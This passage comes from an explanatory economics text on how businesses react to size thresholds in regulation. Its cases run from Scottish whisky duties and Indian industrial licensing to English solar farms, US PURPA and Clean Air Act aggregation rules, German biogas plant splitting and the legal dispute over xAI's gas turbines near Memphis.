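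An earlier reform helps to separate the two. After Parliament lowered the minimum still size in 1816 and cut the duty the following year, the number of licensed distilleries rose from 36 to 108 in a year, and later to 147. This was before the heavy fines of 1822, so better terms alone could bring distillers into the legal trade. But the number had fallen to 111 by 1823. By then Parliament had more than doubled the malt tax, and one licensed distiller in Ross-shire complained that officials were doing little about illicit competitors. The earlier reform may have failed because it was too small, because enforcement was too weak, or both.

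Some landlords evicted tenants who distilled illegally. Others protected them, since whisky money helped pay the rent. In 1820 the Duke of Gordon, who owned the smuggling district of Glenlivet, told the House of Lords that he and other landowners would help suppress the trade if the government made legal distilling practicable. The pressure from landlords after 1823 was therefore partly a result of the reform.

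The lower duty best explains the surge in legal production, since fines alone could have closed illicit stills without making licensed ones profitable. The reform also divided the smugglers. George Smith of Glenlivet took out a licence, and his neighbours threatened him for it. The new terms were of little use to people whose stills held less than 40 gallons, unless they could afford a larger still. Fines and evictions probably did more than the lower duty to stop these small distillers, and illicit distilling survived in the remoter Highlands and islands until the 1840s.

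## India: capacity licences, cotton mills and small-scale industry

India later protected small manufacturers by reserving products for them, whereas Britain's minimum still size had kept small distillers out of the legal trade. Larger Indian manufacturers needed a licence that set what they could make and how much. Some business groups collected licences they did not use, and many manufacturers stayed small or grew by adding separate factories.

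### A licence for each product

The colonial government accepted the principle of licensing key industries in 1945. Drafting began in 1949, and the law went through three drafts and two select committees before Parliament adopted it as the Industries (Development and Regulation) Act on 12 October 1951 (The India Forum, 2023). The act took effect in May 1952 and placed Indian industry under a pervasive legal framework for the first time (Mehta, *Industrial Licensing*, 1969).

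*Industrial Planning and Licensing Policy* (Hazari, 1966) reviewed industrial licensing for the Planning Commission, which drew up India's five-year plans. The government wanted licensing to steer investment towards the plans' targets, prevent monopoly, protect small producers, spread industry across the regions and ensure factories were large enough to be economic. These aims could conflict, since the cheapest way to meet a target might be one large plant owned by a company that was already dominant.

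A new business needed a licence only if its investment was above an exemption limit, which the government raised from 0.5 million rupees to 1 million in 1960 and 2.5 million in 1964. In 1959, 81 percent of the applications that gave investment figures were for less than 2.5 million rupees, but accounted for only 18 percent of the proposed investment. As with Japan's sales tax, the government could exempt most applicants and still cover most of the activity.

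The exemption did not cover businesses that already had a licence. They needed another one for each new product, even if it required no investment, and for any "substantial expansion", which officials took to mean more than 10 percent of licensed capacity. A factory licensed to make 10,000 bicycles a year could therefore add capacity for 1,000 more without applying, but it needed another licence to make sewing machines with its existing equipment.

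A committee of officials considered the applications. From 1962 the industry ministry sorted products into three lists, which it could change every six months. It granted licences freely for products on one list, sent applications for products on another to the committee, and rejected applications for the rest because the country already had enough capacity. An applicant who needed imported machinery then had to persuade a second committee to release the foreign currency.

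### Licences held in reserve

When officials decided whether an industry had enough capacity, they counted all licensed capacity, whether or not it had been built. A business group could therefore keep competitors out by obtaining licences and not using them. Suppose the plan calls for 100,000 tonnes of a chemical. One group obtains licences for 60,000 tonnes but builds only 20,000, and other companies obtain licences for the remaining 40,000 and build all of it. Officials reject the next applicant because licences already cover the target, although actual capacity is 40,000 tonnes short.

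Hazari suspected the Birla family's business group of doing this. It was the second-largest group in India and had more than 300 companies. Its licence applications from 1957 to June 1966 covered almost every industrial product that India could make.

| Type of proposal | Applications | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| New product | 228 | 102 |
| Substantial expansion | 267 | 149 |
| New undertaking | 443 | 124 |
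| Total | 938 | 375 |

The totals count some applications more than once, because the committee often reconsidered a proposal it had deferred or rejected. Reapplying was useful because a rejected proposal stayed on the waiting list ahead of new ones.

Some of the applicants had almost no business of their own. Manjushree Industries held licences or letters of intent (provisional approvals) for acrylic fibre, bamboo pulp, steel castings and cotton spinning, but it had a share capital of 5,000 rupees and almost no assets. Another Birla company, Bikaner Commercial, won a licence to make industrial explosives but could not raise the money, and proposed to transfer the licence to a tea company under the same management. The group could use its companies to make more applications, like the people who entered the American radio lotteries under many names.

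Of the 375 approved proposals, 209 needed imported machinery but had not reached the foreign-currency committee by September 1966. Hazari wrote that "in a rash mood" one might say the Birlas did not follow up about half their licences. The caution was justified because the two committees' records did not match, and 119 Birla proposals that had received foreign currency were missing from the available licensing papers. Of the 209 approvals, 91 dated from 1964 or later, so some of those projects may just have been slow.

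Foreign currency was scarce for everyone. At the start of 1964, 251 licensed proposals had been waiting more than a year for it, and only 47 of them belonged to large or medium-sized groups. An official inquiry that year found that licences often went unused for long periods and that the government did not monitor them systematically, according to the 1991 Project's summary, *Final Report of the Industries Development Procedures Committee*. A holder might therefore leave a licence unused either to block competitors or because it could not get machinery. Hazari thought it "to some extent legitimate" to infer that the Birlas tended to pre-empt capacity, but left open whether they had actually kept competitors out.

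In 1969 a government committee under Subimal Dutt, a senior official, examined a decade of licensing. The 1991 Project's *Report of the Industrial Licensing Policy Enquiry Committee* describes the committee's criticism of large business houses, which had obtained several licences in the same industry, often for excessive capacity. Companies had also misused permission to import machinery, building more capacity than their licences allowed and then asking the government to legalise it. These companies broke the rule, while a group that collected licences it did not need used the rule against its competitors.

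*An Analysis of Dutt Committee Report on Industrial Licensing* (1969), an anonymous pamphlet sympathetic to business, used the committee's own figures to defend most of the large houses. The 73 largest had used 69 percent of their licences, compared with 65 percent for other companies. Excluding licences in their first year, 9.3 percent of the large houses' licences were unused, against 12.4 percent for other companies and 20.4 percent for individuals. The committee blamed three houses for much of the poor performance and found evidence of pre-emption in only a few cases. It said it was "more common" for companies to build more than their licences allowed.

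The pamphlet also criticised the committee for counting licences without considering how much capacity each one covered. The objection is fair, but it also weakens the pamphlet's own defence, because one unused licence for a very large plant could keep out more competitors than ten for small ones. The evidence supports a charge of hoarding against a few groups, but not against large companies in general.

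The government responded by tightening its control over the large houses. It passed a law against monopolies in 1969, and in 1970 it limited the houses to core, heavy and export industries. It had already removed the licence requirement from about forty industries in 1966. That was a more direct remedy for hoarding, because firms could no longer keep rivals out of those industries by holding licences.

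### Products only small firms could make

From 1967 the government also reserved some products for small-scale industry. *In with the Big, Out with the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2014) reports that the list grew from 47 products to more than 1,000 by 1996. The only criterion in official documents was that small firms should be able to make the product, and an expert committee called the selection arbitrary.

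At first a small-scale business could have up to 500,000 rupees of fixed assets and fewer than 50 employees. The government later dropped the limit on employees and raised the investment ceiling, which reached 30 million rupees in 1997 before falling to 10 million in 1999. Officials valued plant and machinery at the price the owner had originally paid. The ceiling applied to an "industrial undertaking", which could include several factories, so an owner who split machinery to stay below the limit needed separate undertakings, not just separate buildings.

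Large businesses that already made a reserved product could continue, but only at their existing output. Small businesses that grew past the ceiling could get a similar "Carry On Business" licence, which also froze their output. To expand further or to enter the market as a large producer, a company had to commit to exporting at least 75 percent of what it made. A successful small manufacturer that wanted to sell more at home therefore had good reason to stop buying machinery or to start another undertaking.

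In cotton, the government capped the number of looms in the mills, and much of the weaving moved to small sheds of powerlooms (looms driven by electricity). Looms are easy to spread out because each one weaves its own cloth, so J, the cost of joining the pieces, is low. Small producers also benefited from tax exemptions, and a workshop that used power did not have to register as a factory if it had fewer than ten workers. A mill owner who could not add looms had to buy extra cloth from someone else, but the tax and labour rules could make the sheds cheaper even for an owner with room to expand. Because all three rules favoured small weavers, we cannot tell from the move alone how much of it the cap caused.

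### What happened when the limits went

The government began removing products from the reserved list on a large scale in 1997, and by 2008 only about 20 remained. Martin and colleagues used the different removal dates to estimate what reservation had prevented. Their data came from the Annual Survey of Industries, the official survey of registered factories, and covered about 30,000 establishments a year from 2000 to 2007. A quarter of the establishments made at least one reserved product in 2000.

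The basic comparison is:

y = a + t + β × D

Here y is the logarithm of an outcome such as employment, a captures lasting differences between factories, and t changes that affected every factory in a given year. D changes from 0 to 1 when the government stops reserving a factory's main reserved product. β measures how the outcome changed at factories whose product had come off the list, compared with other factories over the same years. The study then separated entrants, which began making a product only after it came off the list, from factories that had made it before.

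| Outcome | All affected factories | Entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | No significant change | +8% |
| Capital | No significant change | +10% |
| Output | +5.2% | About +25% |
| Output per worker | +2.9% | About +17% |
| Average real wage | +2.1% | About +6.5% |

Factories already making the products hardly changed on average, but those below the investment ceiling shrank once they faced competition, while those above it grew. Among existing producers, investment increased most near the ceiling, as one would expect if owners had been holding back to stay eligible. Employment grew most, by nearly 13 percent, at entrants whose machinery had been worth too much for them to qualify before.

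Smaller entrants also raised their output by about 25 percent, although they could legally have made the products all along. Martin and colleagues suggest that these firms had held back because they knew they could not grow past the ceiling, or because protected large producers dominated the market. If the first explanation is right, a threshold can discourage firms that are still well below it.

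Entrants might have been growing anyway, so the study repeated the analysis with false removal dates two years before the real ones and found no effect. The results also held after accounting for factories' tendency to grow when they change products.

To test whether the gains outweighed the losses, the study compared 354 districts by the share of their workers making reserved products in 2000. On average, products that employed 9.5 percent of a district's workers came off the list by 2007. The estimated coefficient of 0.719 implies an employment gain of about 7 percent (0.719 × 0.095 = 0.068 in logarithms). The national gain may have been smaller, because some workers may have moved from neighbouring districts. The estimate for neighbours was consistent with this but not statistically significant. The study found no sign that the reform had pushed workers into unregistered workshops.

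These results concern growth that the ceiling prevented. They do not show how many owners had split their businesses to stay below it, but they do show that reservation was a poor way to create jobs, its main purpose.

The effect of ending industrial licensing is harder to isolate. In July and August 1991 the government scrapped most of the licensing system, devalued the rupee, abolished most import controls and opened the country to more foreign investment. By 1998, 93 percent of industries needed no licence. *The Road to the 1991 Industrial Policy Reforms and Beyond* (Mohan 2018) notes that India's economy had grown to about five times its 1991 size, but licensing reform was only one possible cause.

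Martin and colleagues review earlier research that found licensing significantly reduced growth and productivity, though the size of the effect varied widely. After the 1991 reforms many small firms entered, yet state-owned companies and older manufacturers remained dominant. If the hoarding of unused licences had been the main barrier to competitors, the end of licensing should have weakened the established companies more than it did.

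### A threshold without bunching

Indian labour law adds another size threshold. Under the Industrial Disputes Act, a manufacturing plant with more than 100 full-time workers needs government permission to dismiss even one. *Small by Choice* (Padmakumar 2022) reports that owners consider this expensive because labour courts are slow and inspectors can demand bribes, which tend to rise with the number of workers. In 1998 India had one labour court for every 437,868 workers, and in 2020 more than a third of the roughly 100,000 pending cases were over three years old.

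A rule of this kind can make one extra worker very costly. In the study's model, a plant pays the ordinary wage for each full-time worker until it passes the threshold, and then pays a surcharge on all of them. If the surcharge is 5 percent, 100 workers cost 100 wages but 101 workers cost 106.05 (101 × 1.05), so the 101st worker adds about six wages. French firms face a similar jump at 50 employees and bunch at 49, but Indian plants do not bunch at 100.

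Padmakumar used a change in the rule to test whether Indian owners either ignore the law or comply at little cost. From 2014, several states raised the threshold from 100 to 300 workers, each in its own year. The study used survey data for 1999 to 2018 to compare how often plants moved into a larger size group in states that had and had not made the change.

After the reform, plants were 5 percentage points more likely to grow past 100 full-time workers from one year to the next, and 5 points less likely to grow past 300. Growth past the other sizes in the comparison did not change significantly, and the effects began only in the year of the reform. This is strong evidence that the threshold held plants back, because the obstacle to growth moved from 100 workers to 300 when the law changed.

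Plants do not bunch at the threshold because workers keep leaving and replacing them quickly is costly. An owner near the threshold also recruits less eagerly, since growing past it would be expensive. If many workers leave and quick recruitment is costly, staying at exactly 100 is not worth the effort, so the plant shrinks to 96 or 91, recruits slowly and shrinks again. In Padmakumar's model, plants bunch only if few workers leave or if the cost of recruiting does not rise steeply with speed.

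Suppose 1,000 plants are spread evenly across the twenty sizes from 81 to 100 workers, with 50 at each size, and the rule keeps another 50 plants from growing past 100 workers. If those 50 all stayed at exactly 100 workers, the number of plants at that size would double from 50 to 100, which would be obvious on a chart. If the same 50 were spread evenly across the twenty sizes, each size would have an average of 52.5 plants, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

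Bunching is thus good evidence that a rule affects behaviour, but its absence is only weak evidence that the rule has no effect. Bunching is most informative when owners can choose an exact size and keep to it, as the builder of a power station can. Where size fluctuates, researchers have to follow individual firms over time or study what happens when the threshold moves.

Owners could also grow without crossing the threshold by using contract workers from a staffing company, because the law counts only workers whom the plant hires directly. After the reform, contract workers made up a smaller share of the workforce at plants near 100 full-time workers and a larger share at those near 300. Plants adjusted their use of machinery in the same way. Like the Scottish distillers who sped up their stills, these owners produced more without increasing what the law measured.

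Apart from avoiding the law, plants could save money by using contract workers, who earn about 20 percent less than regular ones. But lower wages cannot easily explain why their use changed specifically around the old and new thresholds. In the model, removing the rule would eventually raise full-time employment by an estimated 9 percent and output by 4 percent in the states that changed it. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions about recruitment, whereas the two shifts of 5 percentage points come directly from the data.

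### Many factories in place of one

Large Indian manufacturers often expand by opening another factory. Anand, Subramanian and Thomas (2024), in *Multiplying Multi-Plants and Large Plant Size*, found that much of this expansion was not visible in official statistics. The Annual Survey of Industries lets a company file one return for several factories in the same state if at least two have 100 or more employees, and researchers had often treated each return as a single factory.

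*The Multi-Plant Trap* (2025), by the same authors, gives the example of a manufacturer that had 11 factories in a single state in 2005 and 58 in 2023. The survey recorded these as one establishment that grew from 14,000 workers to 76,000. The average factory had about 1,300 workers in both years.

Establishments with several factories employed 9.8 percent of non-managerial manufacturing workers in 2000 and 25.2 percent in 2022. In labour-intensive industries such as clothing, their share rose from 9.4 to 32.6 percent. The survey does not give the size of each factory in a joint return, so Anand and colleagues assumed that their sizes varied in the same way as those of factories that filed separately. The table applies this correction to factories with more than 200 workers and shows the size that only the largest 5 percent exceeded.

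| Industries | Measure | Early 2000s | 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | Official figure | 1,741 | 2,010 |
| All manufacturing | Corrected estimate | 1,549 | 1,551 |
| Labour-intensive | Official figure | 2,104 | 2,294 |
| Labour-intensive | Corrected estimate | 2,050 | 1,699 |

A separate economic census from 2012–13 supports the assumption, because its distribution of factory sizes closely matches that of factories filing alone. But the correction may be too strong for the biggest companies. The manufacturer with 58 factories averaged about 1,300 workers in each, roughly twice the corrected average for labour-intensive factories with more than 200 workers. The safer conclusion is that large factories grew much less than the official figures suggest, rather than that they shrank.

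Dividing production this way probably reduces output per worker, though by how much is uncertain. Among establishments with 200 workers, those with a single factory produced about 9 percent more per worker than those with several. At 1,000 workers the gap was more than 21 percent. However, as Anand and colleagues acknowledge, this partly compares large factories with small ones, since a joint return for 1,000 workers might cover five factories of 200. The gap is consistent with economies of scale, but it does not mean that a company could raise output per worker by 21 percent by merging its factories.

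In 2013, the largest 5 percent of Bangladeshi clothing factories with more than 200 workers each employed over 2,160 people. The corrected cutoff for India was 1,549. Bangladeshi factories exported about 95 percent of their output, against 37 percent in India. Larger factories may have made Bangladesh more competitive, but export orders also allow factories to grow, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference in exports came from factory size.

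Companies have ordinary reasons to spread out. Several modest plots are easier to buy than one huge site, and smaller factories can be closer to workers' homes, which helps clothing companies recruit and keep women. The chief executive of the manufacturer with dozens of factories told the researchers that larger factories would make the company more competitive abroad, but it kept them smaller because it feared being at a disadvantage in disputes with governments and workers. Closing a factory with 500 workers costs less than closing one with 5,000, and if one factory loses an order, the company can move its workers to another.

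Most of this is distribution rather than splitting, because the factories are generally not below any legal threshold. The manufacturer with 58 factories was far above both labour-law limits, and Anand and colleagues found that companies tried to keep factories small at every size, not just near the thresholds. *The Multi-Plant Trap* says that having several factories helps companies stay below these thresholds, which may be true of some, especially where the limit is now 300 workers or where contract workers keep the full-time count low.

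Contract labour seems to provide some of the same flexibility. Among establishments with more than 200 workers, those with a single factory used a higher share of contract workers at every size than those with several. A company that can move staff between factories has less need for workers it can easily dismiss.

In the earlier inequality, the company gives up its economies of scale, S, to reduce the risk of a costly dispute rather than to escape a licence. Raising the labour-law threshold from 100 workers to 300 helps a factory with 95 workers grow, but gives a company with 1,300 workers in each factory little reason to build one for 5,000.

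## Power stations and factories built just under a permit threshold

Indian factory owners near the 100-worker threshold could not easily keep their workforce at an exact number, but solar developers can choose a farm's capacity to a tenth of a megawatt (MW). In England, they repeatedly chose 49.9 MW because solar farms above 50 MW needed consent from the national government. In the United States and Germany, owners could also divide one large plant into several smaller ones next to each other, so regulators wrote rules for counting neighbouring units as one.

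### England's 49.9-megawatt solar farms

English councils decided whether to approve solar farms below 50 MW, according to the House of Commons Library's *Planning for solar farms* (2024). Larger farms counted as nationally significant infrastructure under the Planning Act 2008, so their developers faced a slower and more expensive national process.

Solar Energy UK, the industry's trade body, counted 174 built or planned projects in England at 49.9 MW and none between 50 and 99.9 MW. IPE Real Assets, an investment magazine, looked at 1,844 ground-mounted projects from 2010 to 2024 that had permission or were waiting for a decision. Only 12 were above 50 MW. Those averaged 392 MW, and the smallest was 138 MW.

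The empty range above the 50-MW threshold also suggests how much capacity developers would give up to avoid the national process. A developer with land for 60 MW had to give up only 10 MW, while one with land for 400 MW would have had to give up 350. The developer of the 138-MW farm chose national consent over losing 88 MW. Developers who stood to lose less apparently decided the extra capacity wasn't worth going through the process.

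Most of these developers kept their projects small rather than splitting them, but the government still counted this as a loss. In a House of Lords debate in May 2025, a minister said a large number of projects were "artificially capping their capacity" just below the threshold (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The minister blamed better solar panels, which had pushed ordinary mid-sized farms over a threshold that Parliament set in 2008. Technology also overtook the thresholds in computer export controls, when office servers became as fast as old supercomputers.

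The government first proposed a new threshold of 150 MW for solar and 100 MW for onshore wind. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's summary of the proposal, *Proposed planning policy for wind and solar farms*, describes many solar projects just below 50 MW and many others at about 150 MW, with developers apparently forced to "go large or cut scale". Ministers later chose 100 MW for both technologies, partly for consistency, according to Solar Power Portal's *Infrastructure planning order puts legislation in place for higher solar NSIP threshold*. The change took effect on 31 December 2025.

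Developers of farms between 50 and 100 MW gained most from the change. The old limit had put them through a process meant for much larger projects, and Local Government Lawyer reports that the government, in its impact assessment, expected their planning costs to fall. But the new threshold lies inside the old gap, which ran from 50 to 138 MW, so a developer with land for 120 MW now has a reason to build only 99.9 MW. It is too early to tell whether many will do so. *6 months on Opportunities and risks for medium utility scale solar developers*, from the consultancy Frankham in June 2026, was still comparing the council route for farms of 51 to 100 MW with the national one, which the government was also reforming.

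### Where to measure a solar farm

Solar panels produce direct current (DC), which inverters turn into the alternating current (AC) used by the grid. Panels rarely reach their rated output, so developers often install more panel capacity than the inverters can handle, which lets the inverters run near full output for more of the day. Such a farm's DC capacity is larger than its AC capacity, and may be over the threshold even if the AC capacity is under it.

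Someone asked the Planning Inspectorate, the agency that examines national applications, about a proposed 49-MW solar farm with 205,656 panels, each 1.66 metres by 1 metre. They suspected that the developer had understated the capacity to keep the decision with the council. The panels would reach 50 MW at only 243 watts each. At 330 watts, an ordinary rating for a modern panel of that size, they would total about 68 MW.

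Since January 2024, national planning policy has measured a solar farm's capacity by the combined AC capacity of its inverters. Counting the panels would have penalised developers who had sound engineering reasons to add more of them. But inverter capacity is a poor proxy for what neighbours mostly object to, which is the land a solar farm covers, because that depends on the panels.

American courts also spent years on the question of how to measure a plant's capacity. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) makes electricity companies buy power from small renewable producers, which may have no more than 80 MW at one site. Broadview Solar planned a Montana farm with 160 MW of panels and a 50-MW battery, but its inverters could send out only 80 MW. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which administers the limit, first decided that the farm was too big, then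 reversed that decision. The developer's law firm, Orrick, says in *Broadview Appellate Victory Offers Strong Support for Renewables Projects* (2025) that it persuaded FERC to do so.

On a clear day at noon, ignoring losses, the panels would produce 160 MW. The inverters would send 80 MW to the grid, the battery could absorb 50, and the remaining 30 would be wasted. After sunset the battery would keep supplying the grid. Over a year the farm could sell up to twice as much electricity as a farm with 80 MW of panels, though both would have the same official capacity. Scottish distillers had done something similar when they ran more wash through a still of the same size.

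Electricity companies challenged FERC's decision. The D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2023 under a doctrine that told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in 2024 and sent the case back, as Troutman Energy Report's *Divided Panel of the D.C. Circuit Upholds FERC's Interpretation of PURPA* (2025) recounts. The companies argued that capacity meant the panels' maximum DC output. In September 2025 a divided D.C. Circuit (2025) rejected this argument without deferring to FERC. The majority said that PURPA limits the capacity of a "facility", which means all its components working together, and that only AC power is usable on the grid.

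That is a natural reading of a law about selling electricity, but it weakens the limit, because a company that has to buy a producer's output is affected by the yearly total as well as the peak. The rule places no burden on small producers. The limit now depends on the inverter rating. An owner could add inverters later, much as the Russian weapons laboratory could add processors to its servers, but the electricity buyer has a meter on the line and would notice the extra power.

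### One mile, then ten

To apply an 80-MW limit to each site, FERC had to define a site. Its old rule combined the capacity of projects that were within one mile of each other, used the same energy resource and had the same or affiliated owners. A company that wanted 240 MW of wind power could therefore build three 80-MW projects 1.1 miles apart. Landowners and electricity buyers argued that a gap of more than a mile should create only a presumption that projects were separate, which they could challenge with other evidence. FERC disagreed and confirmed that such a gap guaranteed separate treatment, according to Stoel Rives' *FERC Confirms That Its "One-Mile" Rule is a Safe Harbor*.

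Buyers kept complaining that developers were spacing projects just over a mile apart to stay eligible, and FERC changed the rule in July 2020. The table applies to projects with affiliated owners and the same energy resource.

| Distance between projects | Old rule | Rule from 31 December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One mile or less | Same site | Same site |
| More than one mile, less than ten | Separate sites | Presumed separate, but opponents can challenge this |
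| Ten miles or more | Separate sites | Separate sites |

FERC now measures the distance between the nearest pieces of generating equipment, such as two turbines or panels, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC's Revised PURPA Regulations Give States More Flexibility* (2020). The choice of measuring points matters because a wind farm can be several miles across.

In the middle range, opponents have to show that the projects are really one. FERC's order, *Qualifying Facility Rates and Requirements* (2020), lists the kinds of evidence they can use. These include physical links, such as shared control rooms, access roads or grid connections, and business links, such as common financing, the same customer, or construction by the same company within twelve months. Like the FCC's questions about de facto control, these factors give regulators discretion, so a developer cannot be sure before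 building whether its projects will be treated as one.

Solar and environmental groups sued, and their *Petitioners' Opening Brief* argued that FERC had designed the ten-mile rule to disqualify more projects rather than to define a site. Few people would call the area within ten miles of a turbine a site, since it covers about 314 square miles, compared with about 3 for the area within one mile. But the rule presumes that projects between one and ten miles apart are separate, so the ten-mile distance only determines where an opponent may try to prove otherwise.

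The *Petitioners' Reply Brief* (2022) also objected that the ten-mile rule was retroactive. Developers had spaced their projects according to the earlier one-mile rule, and the new rule could apply when they renewed their certification. FERC limited this by allowing challenges only to renewals that made substantive changes. An appeals court upheld the ten-mile rule in 2023.

Some of the burden falls on owners who have not split anything. A company with half a megawatt of solar panels on each of thirty supermarkets in a city has 15 MW in total, far below the limit, but it may still have to track which systems have affiliated owners and how far apart they are. Taft's *Revision of PURPA Regulations in FERC Order 872*, a law firm's analysis, warned of new requirements for small systems like these on customers' premises.

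A developer who wants certainty now has to leave ten-mile gaps. Three projects in a line would span at least 20 miles, up from just over 2. That makes it harder to find land and share staff, so S goes up. J rises much less, because each project can sell its electricity through the existing grid. A distance rule works best when the units are of little use unless they are close together.

### German biogas plants and the twelve-month rule

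German farmers make biogas by fermenting manure and crops in a sealed tank called a digester, then burn the gas in an engine to generate electricity. Grid companies must buy the electricity at a price fixed by law. Smaller plants earn more per kilowatt-hour than larger ones, according to *Motion for a temporary injunction moved by an electricity producer* (2009), a press release from Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht. Owners responded by splitting their plants, a practice German lawyers call *Anlagensplitting*.

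Suppose the law pays 10 cents a kilowatt-hour for a plant's first 500 kilowatts of capacity and 8 cents for the rest. A single 2,000-kilowatt plant earns an average of 8.5 cents, while four 500-kilowatt plants in the same field earn 10 cents for every kilowatt-hour. Running for 8,000 hours a year, either arrangement produces 16 million kilowatt-hours, so splitting brings in an extra €240,000 a year.

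The law of 2004 treated several units as one plant if shared equipment or structures that they needed to operate connected them directly. An owner could avoid this by giving each unit its own equipment. The law that took effect on 1 January 2009 looked instead at location and timing. Section 19, in the text published by the University of Bayreuth, treated several plants as one if they met four conditions:

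- they were on the same plot of land or otherwise in immediate proximity
- they used the same kind of renewable energy
- the price of their electricity depended on the plant's size
- they started operating within twelve consecutive calendar months.

The law applied this test only to the price for the newest generator. In the example, the first plant would still earn 10 cents, and the other three would earn 8 cents each. The average would be 8.5 cents, the same as one large plant would earn, so there would be no gain from splitting.

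Section 19 applied regardless of who owned the plants. Grid companies therefore did not have to investigate contracts or corporate control, and an owner could not avoid the rule by putting each plant in a separate company. But the rule could also combine the plants of two neighbours who had no business connection. If both plants started up in the same year, the second would earn less because of the first.

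Existing plants were a harder problem because their owners had borrowed and built on the old terms. In a 2008 submission to the German parliament, the Bundesverband Biogene und Regenerative Kraft- und Treibstoffe, a biofuel trade association, objected that the rule would retroactively cut these plants' income. In February 2009, the constitutional court refused an electricity producer's request to suspend the rule. Parliament then exempted, from 2010, plants built as separate modules before 2009.

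Under the twelve-month condition, an owner could still add a second plant at the higher price by waiting until the thirteenth month. Germany's Federal Court of Justice made this harder in October 2013. According to a law firm's account, Paluka's *Newsletter Biogas Dezember 2013* (2013), the court defined a plant as all the equipment that belongs together functionally, is necessary for operation and stands close together. A second engine on the same digester was therefore part of the first plant, however long the owner had waited. To earn the higher price, the owner would also have to build a second digester, which wastes more money. The ruling also applied to farmers who had added a second engine years later only because they had more manure.

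### When several chimneys are one polluter

The US Clean Air Act applies its strictest rules to "major" sources of pollution, defined by how many tons a plant emits or could emit in a year. For many new plants in areas that meet air-quality standards, the threshold is 250 tons of a common pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. For hazardous pollutants, it is 10 tons of one substance or 25 tons of all of them together. The builder of a major source must get a permit before construction and install the best available pollution controls.

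An owner could avoid all this by treating each chimney as a separate source. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore uses an aggregation rule with three parts, which Alonso (2012) traces to regulations of 1980 and to the idea that a source should match the "common sense notion of plant". Regulators add up emissions from separate units only if the units:

1. belong to the same industrial group
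2. are under common control
3. stand on contiguous or adjacent land.

All three must be true, which protects small businesses from being counted together with their neighbours. Two unrelated workshops that share a wall are separate sources, though two unrelated biogas plants in Germany might have been treated as one. But a large operator can also use each condition to keep its units from being counted together, by selling one of them, moving it further away or arguing that it belongs to a different industry.

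Most of the litigation has been about the word "adjacent". Summit Petroleum owned a plant in Michigan that removed sulphur from natural gas, and the wells that supplied it. The wells were spread over about 43 square miles, between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant, and Summit did not own the land in between, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Vacates EPA's Determination Over Agency's Interpretation of "Adjacent"*. Counted together, the wells and the plant were a major source that needed an operating permit.

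EPA had never set a maximum distance for adjacent land. It argued, Power Magazine reports, that the wells and the plant depended on one another and together made a single product. In *Summit Petroleum Corporation v. EPA* (2012), the Sixth Circuit rejected that approach by two votes to one. It held that adjacency depends on physical distance, and that EPA could not rely on the relationship between two sites to treat them as adjacent.

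There are good arguments for testing by function and for testing by distance. Gas from Summit's wells was of little use until the plant had treated it, so a test of function reflects how the business worked. It also prevents an owner from escaping just by lengthening a pipe. But companies can measure distance before they build, while they cannot easily predict how an official will judge interdependence. Bumpers and Williams (2013), in *Sixth Circuit Pushes Back on EPA Oil and Gas Source Aggregation*, stress how much this can affect whether a project goes ahead. The type of harm matters too. Fumes from a well eight miles away may hardly affect the plant's neighbours, but nitrogen oxides contribute to smog over a whole region, so for smog the total emissions matter more than the distance between sources.

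EPA has changed its position several times. Morgan Lewis' *Aggregation of Emissions Units for Purposes of Defining “Major” Sources* describes how a 2007 memorandum made physical proximity the most important factor, and a 2009 memorandum revoked it and allowed officials to consider function again. Guidance from 2019, still in effect according to Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, relies on proximity alone, but owners have to guess how far apart facilities must be to count as separate.

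EPA now helps data-centre developers with that question. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* reports that the agency's website links to advice on how to ensure that regulators do not add up emissions from nearby sites under common control. In July 2026, environmental groups gave notice that they would sue over two data-centre campuses in San Antonio, Texas, with two gas power plants and 151 backup diesel generators. WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026) reports their allegation that the developers divided one large source among several permits for small ones. Whether the sites count as one source could depend on their industrial group as well as the distance between them, since one business processes data and the other generates electricity.

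### xAI's turbines on trailers

The dispute over the gas turbines at xAI's data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, is about which turbines to count. In January 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, applied for a permit for 15 turbines at its first Memphis site. Aerial photographs showed 35 that April, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, whose lawyers are now suing the company. By the time the county health department approved the 15 in July, xAI had removed the others, which the department maintained had needed no permit because they were temporary.

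The company next installed turbines just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second data centre. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would be exempt because each would stay on a trailer, which made it "mobile", and would be there for less than twelve months. By December there were 27, and Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported in June that the number had risen from 18 to 57.

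The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed in April by the civil rights organisation, counts the first 27 turbines as one power plant that could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold. That averages 63 tons a turbine, so a typical turbine would be well below the threshold alone, but four would exceed it. All 27 stood on one property belonging to an xAI subsidiary, so it would be hard to argue that they were not on adjacent land or under common control. The exemption mattered because mobile machines are not part of a stationary source, so their emissions do not count toward its total.

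The complaint cites EPA standards that treat a turbine as stationary if it does not move while working, even if mounted on a vehicle. On 30 October 2026, federal judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that xAI said it had relied on the state's view. Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its position, but held that the regulator's position did not bind the court. The ruling allows the case to continue but does not settle what xAI might owe.

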